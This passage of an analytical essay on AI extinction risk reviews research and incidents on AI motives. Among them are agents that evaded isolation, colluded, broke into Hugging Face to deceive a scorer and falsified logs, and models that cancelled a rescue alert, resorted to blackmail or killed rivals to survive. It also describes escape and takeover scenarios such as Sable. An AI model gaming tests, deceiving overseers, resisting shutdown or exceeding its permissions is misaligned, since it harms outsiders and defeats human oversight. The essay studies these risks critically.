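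These results don't show that the model hates people. Most of its answers were ordinary, and the hostile ones were only statements in a chat, many of which resembled a film villain's lines. The researchers also chose the eight questions, and the effect was weaker on a wider set. But the hostile statements appeared even though nobody had trained the model to be hostile to humans.

### Villains in the training data

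OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match recognisable patterns in text, and compared the features before and after the bad training. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. They found the same effect with several other sets of bad examples, in models with no safety training, and in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

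Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from. In four models with public weights, bad training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Turning features down brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

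However, fine-tuning the models on those human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Apparently a model has to be trained to answer as a villain, not just trained on more text about villains. This is mildly reassuring about the science fiction on the internet, although the models had already been trained on many such stories before the experiment added more.

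Researchers don't agree that the model simply changes character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages the model's ability to simulate any character. The study tested this by having models answer questionnaires as various people, and comparing the original models with versions trained on harmful and on harmless data. The distinction affects the danger, because a villain could pursue a plan for years, whereas a system that can no longer keep its characters distinct would be erratic, and probably easier to notice and stop.

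### Choosing between lives

Other researchers ask models directly what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two at a time and made them choose one. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treated as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

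*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When asked open-ended questions instead of being given two options, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

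Mazeika and colleagues also measured how the models trade lives against each other. For *N* people from a given country, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

and looked for the numbers at which two countries had equal utility. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans.

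A model that values people so unequally is not a good guardian, but it isn't indifferent to them. An AI that gave human lives no weight would have no exchange rate between them. In the inequality *c* > *w* + *b*, these preferences would make *w* positive. But the logarithm is a reason for caution, because it adds the same amount each time the number of lives doubles. On this curve, saving 8 billion people instead of 4 billion would be worth no more than saving two instead of one, though the curve may not hold at that scale.

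Two other results are relevant to takeover. Larger models tended to rank outcomes lower when those outcomes gave an AI coercive power, though there were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their strongest preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't mean that present models actively resist such changes.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. This fits Pope's view that the minds we are likely to build fall within a small part of the range of possible minds better than it fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on how vast that range is.

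One criticism is that a forced choice can depend on things that have nothing to do with values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied choices between investments and found that models were coherent about the economic content, but also sensitive to the order of the options and to which others were available. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels a simple bias towards option A. But a model that always answered "A" out of habit would then look indifferent between the two outcomes.

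### When a preference changes nothing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) make a more damaging criticism in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that models choose consistently. For seven models, the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

Zhou and Ackerman asked AI models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations, supposedly for a competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from terminal illness. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. Three other AI systems compared 8,400 of these pairs without knowing which version was which. Zhou and Ackerman also made other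 changes to the prompt for comparison.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked highly | Prize the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Prize that would cause harm | No prize | 40.5% |

Offering the models prizes they preferred made no detectable difference to their essays, with results close to the half expected by chance. Essays written for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than those written for a competition with nothing at stake. The models were able to write better, since a strong appeal improved their work. The prizes still made no detectable difference when the models could reason before writing.

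If these measured preferences don't motivate anything, GPT-4o's preference for itself over an American is weak evidence of a selfish AI. For the same reason, a preference for saving lives is weak evidence that a future AI would give up a month of expansion to spare us.

But the experiment doesn't prove that models have no motives. Models did worse work for harmful causes, so some values did affect their behaviour, perhaps because developers had trained them against those causes. Earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman mention, found that models' preferences did predict both their refusals and their advice on donations. A model might also treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as fiction. Cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the most capable models.

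### Amodei's case against the single goal

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses research on personas to dispute the classical picture of a maximiser. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he starts from a version of the instrumental convergence argument, in which an AI trained on many different tasks learns to seek power in general and ends up taking it from humans.

Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. It assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal and works out its methods purely from that goal. He says Anthropic's research has found that models are far more psychologically complex. They acquire a range of humanlike motives, or personas, from the text they first learn from, and he believes later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal from nothing. Later training can also teach a model how to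 do its tasks, so it doesn't have to discover that power would help.

He has a commercial interest in people believing that companies like his can build AI safely, but he doesn't conclude that it is safe. He rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and still considers it a real risk. His examples of how it might happen include:

- A model learns from science fiction about AI rebellions that AI systems are supposed to rebel.
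- It takes a moral idea to an extreme and decides to exterminate humans because they eat animals.
- It concludes that it is in a video game which it can win only by defeating every other player.
- It develops a personality that in a human we would call paranoid or violent.
- It seeks power because it has the character of someone who enjoys power, not because power serves a further goal.

In all of these cases, the AI kills people because of what it believes or feels about them, or because killing them is its aim. Their deaths are not a side effect, as the deaths of ants are when builders pour concrete over them. If Amodei is right about where the danger lies, the slogan's claim that the AI does not hate us is wrong for at least some of the AI systems that might kill us.

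Amodei's best evidence is an experiment with Claude, Anthropic's model, in the company's real training environments. The instructions told Claude not to cheat, but the tasks made cheating possible. Amodei reports that after cheating, Claude decided it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways, much like the models trained on insecure code. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the company understand the tasks, so cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad.

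A one-line change to the instructions is an easy fix, but Anthropic had to discover the problem first. Amodei fears that training contains a vast number of such traps, and that developers may notice some of them only when it is too late. MIRI would add that good behaviour after such a correction may be superficial, because in its view a system can give the answers its developers want in an ethics test without having human values.

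### Which motives the evidence favours

The evidence makes total indifference to people less likely in systems like today's than the range of possible minds would suggest. Nearly every character in human writing has some attitude to other people, and a model that plays such characters will have one too. But developers may increasingly train AI by rewarding results, and enough of this training could wear away that attitude, in which case the indifference would come from training rather than being a machine's default.

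Hostility is more plausible than Yudkowsky's chapter implies, because models can learn it from us and training on a narrow task can bring it out by accident. It would also make *w* negative, which is worse than indifference in one respect, since an AI might then kill people even if it would lose nothing by sparing them. But the hostility that researchers have produced so far is easy to reverse, and no developer would want to keep it.

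Concern for people also becomes more likely, because developers deliberately select helpful and considerate personas. Even very slight concern could sometimes be enough to stop an AI from wiping out humanity. There is much less evidence that this concern would survive a conflict with the AI's other goals.

A persona may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence would want. If a few hundred examples can turn a villain back into a polite assistant, neither persona seems to reflect a final goal that would last through years of further training and self-improvement. Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests, and that a model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally to make it believe it was not being tested.

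Comparing the persona to a role and the underlying model to an actor with private aims may itself be anthropomorphic, because nobody has shown that the model has aims of its own. Present models might have no lasting goals beyond those of the characters they play. A superintelligence that planned over decades would need more stable goals, and we can't tell from talking to today's models whether those would come from the considerate assistant, the villain or neither.

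## Experiments and incidents with present AI systems

AI agents are models that use software and run commands over many steps, so they leave a record of what they do as well as what they say. That record can help researchers determine whether present systems already harm people, including those not involved in their task, as a means to an unrelated goal.

An AI agent may do harm because it gives no weight to the victim, as the argument from atoms assumes. But it may also have mistaken a real situation for a simulation, played a role the prompt suggested, or exceeded a limit it understood. These explanations can overlap, since an agent may ignore a limit because it gives no weight to the people the limit protects.

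### What models say they would do

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models pursue instrumental goals more often after reinforcement learning. They suspected that such training teaches a model to find its own methods, including ones nobody wanted. They reported cases in which a model told to make money set out to copy itself.

InstrumentalEval is a benchmark of 76 written scenarios that test for behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring, deception and self-replication. A second AI model judges the answers. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a version in which the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5. With 76 scenarios, one changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The study also checks how often different judges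 agree.

The benchmark mostly measures what models say. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) counts an answer if it proposes or endorses a strategy such as evading monitoring, so a model can score badly without taking any action. The study also adds a short instruction for or against such behaviour and measures the difference in the rate of these answers. The rate is weaker evidence of a lasting goal the more a single sentence can change it.

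It is also hard to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing finished models, because they differ in size, data and safety training too. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* instead compares successive training stages of OLMo-3, a family of open models.

### Harm to invented people

The best-known experiment on harm to people is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from several companies control of email at fictional firms. In its most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room in conditions that would kill him. Most of the models, in at least some runs, cancelled the automatic alert that would have brought help. Nobody had told them to harm him, but his death would remove an obstacle, so this is a small-scale example of the obstacle route.

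Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived. The designers had closed off the gentler options, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers could easily recognise the plot. Role-play is therefore a serious alternative to indifference as an explanation of the model's behaviour. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it had written that the situation was real than when it had written that it was a test, which counts against role-play. But the researchers did not control which the model believed, and its statements about its beliefs may be wrong.

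*ManagerBench* (2025) tests models on ordinary business decisions. In each scenario, a model must choose between an action that achieves an operational goal but harms people and a safe one that achieves less. In a parallel set of control scenarios, the harmful action threatens only inanimate objects. The control identifies models that avoid anything that sounds dangerous, since they sacrifice the goal in these scenarios too.

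*ManagerBench* found that many leading models consistently chose to harm people, while others were so cautious that they became ineffective. The models' harm ratings agreed with human ratings, so the paper attributes the harmful choices to "flawed prioritization" rather than a failure to recognize harm.

A choice of this kind shows only that the harm counted for less than the goal (in the terms used earlier, that *w* was smaller than *c*), not that it counted for nothing. To test for total indifference, researchers would have to make the gain trivial and see whether the model still chose harm, which is the case at issue in the dispute over slight concern.

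Researchers have more recently tried to make the test settings less dramatic. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful. They varied whether anyone was monitoring, how clear the instructions were, how much was at stake and whether an honest route was available. They scored each run mainly by its effects on the computer rather than by what the model said.

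Across 1,680 runs, instrumental misbehaviour was rare but appeared in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three of the tasks for 84.9 per cent. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 86 cases, or about 5 per cent of the runs. A universal tendency of capable agents should be spread more evenly, so the concentration suggests that a developer's training choices and the details of the task matter a great deal. None of these tasks put a life at risk, so the study is better evidence about whether models break instructions than about whether they would harm people.

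### Agents short of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a simulated grid where every action uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt lists these options but does not tell the agents to survive.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and nothing to collect. Standing still uses one unit per step, so killing the other agent could roughly double the time an agent has left. In a separate test, the agents are told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison will soon kill them. The table shows the results for six of the eight models.

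| Model | Killed or tried to kill | The same, when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

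One attacker sent its victim a message that fits the argument from atoms: "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings."

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, learned from human writing. The table fits that conclusion poorly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials to stay alive but walked into lethal poison every time it was ordered to. They also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count as larger models, never attacked.

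The samples are also small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. If the game sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap at least as large as five attacks versus one would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

Role-play explains the results at least as well. On this account, the prompt describes starvation and mentions killing as a remedy, and the language model continues the story. Preliminary trials with milder words than "kill" gave similar results, which rules out the word itself as the cause, but the model could still have been role-playing. The experiment also gave the starving agents no other goal, so they were not harming anyone as a means to something unrelated. The victims were other simulated agents, whose deaths a model might reasonably treat as unimportant.

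### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

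METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

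The trouble began with 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents had found another way to produce correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not reached by the intended method, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

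They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. METR had AI models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
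| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR warns that it had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents wanted to pass a test and had nothing against Hugging Face.

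OpenAI had not set up any check of their methods, so the scorer they feared did not exist. They could have passed by handing in the answers they already had, and they broke into another company's systems for an imaginary benefit. This matters for the inequality *c* > *w* + *b* because an AI acts on its own estimate of *c*. Even if the real cost of sparing humans were tiny, that would not protect anyone from an AI that wrongly believed the cost was high.

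Agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task, and in the samples it checked METR found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent acknowledged this and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts therefore don't support an early report in Fortune (2026), published in July, that the AI didn't know it was hacking. They do support a Hugging Face employee quoted in that report, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

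Role-play explains little here either. The task cast the agents as attackers, but in their reasoning they distinguished between the server they had permission to attack and Hugging Face, which they had no permission to attack. They are best described as disregarding a limit they knew about.

Total indifference fits the agents' behavior less well. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it carried on with the intrusion. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The agents seem to have had some slight concern for outsiders, which prevented a few harms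 but not the main one.

They showed more concern for one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something, and one accepted what the agents called "permadeath". A simple drive for self-preservation would not produce this behavior. The sacrifice may have been small, since some had already concluded that their own chances were close to zero, and the model continues to exist after a run ends. Still, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated formed a working alliance within days, which is a reason to doubt that rivalry among AI systems would protect humans.

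OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar conduct more likely. Over one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems they were not meant to touch at an increasing rate. This supports the suspicion that rewarding results can weaken restraint, although OpenAI reports a trend within a training run, not a comparison with a differently trained model.

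METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details, though METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the transcript reading, and other copies of that model had taken part in the incident. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified, and METR could not rule out subtler changes.

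### Models that took the real world for an exercise

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left it connected.

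The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four that the company was real, and it never stopped on that account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had considered whether the internet was real and talked itself out of the idea.
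- **An internal research model** compromised one company's application, later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Misunderstanding explains most of what happened, but it explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. Anthropic says that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But by Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.7 reasoned that way in only two of the four runs. Its behaviour in the other two looks more like that of OpenAI's agents.

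Mythos 5 correctly wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. But it then took the system's 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged, and never reconsidered. This mistake allowed it to continue. Researchers could test whether having a task to finish influenced its conclusion by showing the same clues to a copy with no task and asking whether the environment was real.

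The case is also relevant to Matolcsi's simulation scheme, in which an AI behaves well because it doubts that its world is real. But Mythos 5 concluded that nobody real would get hurt in a simulation. Such doubt could therefore make an AI give less weight to human lives as easily as it could increase the benefit of sparing them.

A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so harm from misunderstanding should become rarer as systems improve, but harm from disregard will not necessarily do so. Of the Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped when it saw that its target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's internal model was also highly capable, yet its agents continued after recognising that they had no permission.

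### From test runs to a superintelligence

The intrusion into Hugging Face shows that an AI can harm outsiders while pursuing an unrelated goal, without malice or a human desire for dominance. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents could keep working for days. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its products.

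That is reassuring about products, but it also means the restraint came largely from the setting. If changing the instructions can make such a large difference, the model may have no settled attitude to outsiders, and someone has to supply the right instructions every time.

The incidents were rare, but that is only partly reassuring. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, a rate of more than 40 per million. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced them. METR's work at OpenAI did not examine the role of training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

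That last gap is hard to fill. The agents at Hugging Face accepted one kind of harm and declined others, so we can't safely extrapolate from stolen credentials to mass killing. Because it would be unethical to risk a real life, experiments that involve a person's death have to use a fictional person, and the model may know the person is fictional.

These agents also lacked the power that premise 1 assumes, since Hugging Face was able to cut them off on 13 July. An agent that behaves well while humans can stop it might behave differently once they can't. Tests on a controllable system can't settle this, whether the results are good or bad.

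The evidence is weakest on final goals. Every agent in these incidents was trying to pass an assigned test. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in METR's analysis showed interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they sought these as a means of passing, which requires only a limited amount of either. These runs don't show whether the agents would have sought more after finishing, because a run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget.

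## Scenario studies of how humans could be killed

Since experiments can't put real lives at risk, some researchers imagine that every human has died, then work backward to ask what could have caused it and whether someone would have had to intend it.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, took this approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

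### RAND's three cases

The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions. Despite that article's title, the team analysed written scenarios rather than playing war games.

| Case | RAND's conclusion | Main difficulty for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely scattered |
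| Engineered diseases | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | Isolated communities would cut themselves off |
| Malicious geoengineering | A true extinction threat | The AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

The last survivors are the hardest to kill. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore also have to find and kill the isolated groups that remained.

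The report itself gives two reasons why survivors might be less safe than this suggests. An AI could combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. A small, scattered population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters, so even if the AI killed only most people, a later disaster could kill the rest.

RAND lists four things an AI would need:

- an objective to cause human extinction
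- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", so the AI would have to intend extinction. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

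RAND's report calls geoengineering a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but adds that AI's role in such a scheme is unclear. The study covers only dangers that humans already know about. A superintelligence might find others, although that objection is difficult to weigh because it would apply to any list of dangers. The report is good evidence that killing everyone with existing tools would be hard, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could do with tools it makes itself.

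### Two kinds of AI

An AI could meet RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, without hating people, because an objective need not be a final goal. An indifferent AI could decide that its plans are safer with no humans left, and then pursue extinction as an instrumental goal. RAND's finding is therefore compatible with the obstacle route in the argument from atoms, but it conflicts with the by-product route.

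That conflict comes from RAND's assumption that the AI acts within today's world, using weapons, laboratories and factories that humans built. The harm arrives as a shock and people adapt to it, so to kill everyone the AI would have to pursue the survivors, which it would do only if it wanted them dead. If an AI had its own expanding industry, the damage would keep growing after the first deaths. An industry the size of today's towns and cities would cover all the land after seven doublings, including the land where isolated communities live, even if the AI never looked for them.

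In the geoengineering case, RAND argues that nobody could heat the planet this much unintentionally, because it would require hiding the work from human observers. This assumes that observers who noticed could stop it. If premise 1 is true, they couldn't, so the AI wouldn't need to hide the work, and waste heat from a large enough industry could make Earth just as hot.

RAND's fourth requirement, that the AI can survive without human maintainers, also narrows the difference between an AI that aims to kill people and one that doesn't. To meet it, an AI must be able to run power stations and make spare parts, so it already has a small industry of its own. If it can also expand that industry, and people can't stop it, it could kill them without having that as an objective.

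Most of Vermeer's advice applies to the first kind of AI. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make existing dangers harder to exploit but would do little against a machine economy that was using up the planet. He also favours research on AI safety, which could help with both kinds.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with the argument from atoms that an AI catastrophe does not require hostility. But they insist that an argument for collapse is not enough to predict extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why people would fail to stop the process, and why none would then survive or adapt. Evidence for one of these steps does not support the whole sequence.

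This demand is fair, and the argument from atoms only partly meets it. Premise 1 explains why people couldn't stop the AI. Continued industrial growth explains why adapting wouldn't save them, but only if the growth reaches every refuge before the AI moves its industry into space. The intrusion into Hugging Face is evidence only for an early step, in which an AI harms outsiders for an unrelated purpose.

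### Sorting scenarios by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of their scenarios would not count as extinction for RAND. A scenario belongs to the first of five categories that fits it:

1. Nobody intends to kill.
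2. A state does.
3. Another institution does, such as a company.
4. An individual or small group does.
5. An AI does.

The first category includes a scenario of death by indifference. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work, and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Humans become a minority of voters. In one region after another, it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines than to grow food, and pollution that is harmless to machines increases. Within a few years of farming ending worldwide, most of the remaining people have starved or died from other side effects.

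In this story, people lose control gradually through markets, courts and elections, rather than in a sudden AI takeover. By the time they protest, they have no influence. The robots' motives are the story's weak point. The robots join the workforce with pledges to give their earnings to charity, and many people regard them as friends, yet the robots let people starve. Critch and Tsimerman attribute this to people's loss of economic and political power, but charities don't normally require their beneficiaries to have any. The story works only if the robots' concern for humans was never real or disappears under competition.

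In the story for the fifth category, an AI trained to imitate people acquires a humanlike desire to survive. It obtains a copy of a more capable system, and the two take over the world in a war that kills a large part of humanity. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable while building an economy that doesn't need people. Then they harvest the biosphere, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material for new machines. The timing fits RAND's point about maintainers, since the AIs don't kill the survivors until they can do without them.

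That ending closely matches Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, but Critch and Tsimerman classify it as intentional. They also apply the legal idea of transferred intent, so if someone means to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result, the whole event counts as intentional. A war between states belongs in the second category even if no government wanted the human race to end.

Whether extinction requires intent therefore depends partly on what the word means. The three routes give different answers:

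| Route | Part that human deaths play in the AI's plan | Critch and Tsimerman's classification | Does the AI have an objective to cause extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | A means of removing a threat | Intentional | Yes, if it regards every human as a threat |
| Resource, where the AI uses human bodies | A certain result of taking the material | Intentional | No |
| By-product | A side effect | Unintentional | No |

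An AI could also end humanity without killing anybody. Critch and Tsimerman are concerned with deaths, so they leave out falling birth rates. But a comfortable population that stopped having children would dwindle as horses did, and eventually disappear. This would take generations, leaving more time for someone to notice and change course.

### The story of Sable

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a single extinction story. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, an advanced reasoning model, and gives it a large set of mathematical problems. Sable uses the opportunity to pursue its own aims, escapes the company's control, and gathers money and helpers.

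Sable then causes a pandemic. It comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document that accompanies a video retelling. The disease weakens humanity but doesn't kill everyone, and the survivors come to depend on AI for medicine and labour. Later, Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs them. Its industry spreads across Earth, makes the planet too hot to live on and consumes its material.

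The Sable story uses all three routes. The pandemic belongs to the obstacle route, because Sable is still weak enough for people to threaten its plans. The people who survive the disease die later as a by-product of Sable's industry, and Sable uses Earth itself as a resource. Sable doesn't need the objective of causing extinction that RAND describes, because what kills the survivors isn't aimed at them.

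On the book's website, under *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the scenario "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to become too attached to one narrative. Each choice in the story may seem plausible by itself, but the combination is unlikely. This caveat protects the book from complaints about details, but it also means the story can only illustrate how extinction might happen and can't be evidence that it is likely.

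*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story uses an especially slow and comprehensible version of the expansion. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped almost straight to superintelligence, leaving out most of the struggle with humans. Everyone would still die, but nearly all the deaths would be by-products of Sable's activities or result from its taking of resources.

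### Humans as a threat to the AI

An indifferent AI would have a reason to kill humans even if their atoms and energy were worth nothing, because they might build a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that to leave humans alone safely, the AI would have to make all its infrastructure robust against any such rival, or monitor clever people who were trying to evade it. He thinks killing humans sounds easier.

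The commenter who had objected to careless claims that death was certain replied that policing humans would take few resources. Several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body, and they could also run the homes and machinery that people depended on. The AI would not have to invent anything new for this, because it would use the same secure robots everywhere else.

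The reply assumes that the AI already has such robots and very efficient computers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a capable mind can physically run on that little power, but nobody has built an artificial one that does. An AI that still depended on today's data centres could not run billions of guards.

An AI could also take away people's means of building a rival. Training an advanced AI requires many specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. An AI that controlled those factories and the large data centres would not need to monitor the whole population. People would be alive but disempowered, because the AI could never allow them an advanced computer industry. On Soares's argument, then, an AI has a strong reason to limit what humans can do, but a reason to kill them only if imposing limits is unreliable or harder than killing them.

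For the same reason, the obstacle route explains mass death better than extinction. The people who could threaten an AI are mostly those with armies, laboratories and electricity. A few thousand survivors on remote islands would not build a superintelligence for a very long time, and they are the people RAND found hardest to reach. An AI that planned far enough ahead might still want them dead, but by the time their descendants became dangerous, it could probably contain them with little effort.

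### Conflict between AIs

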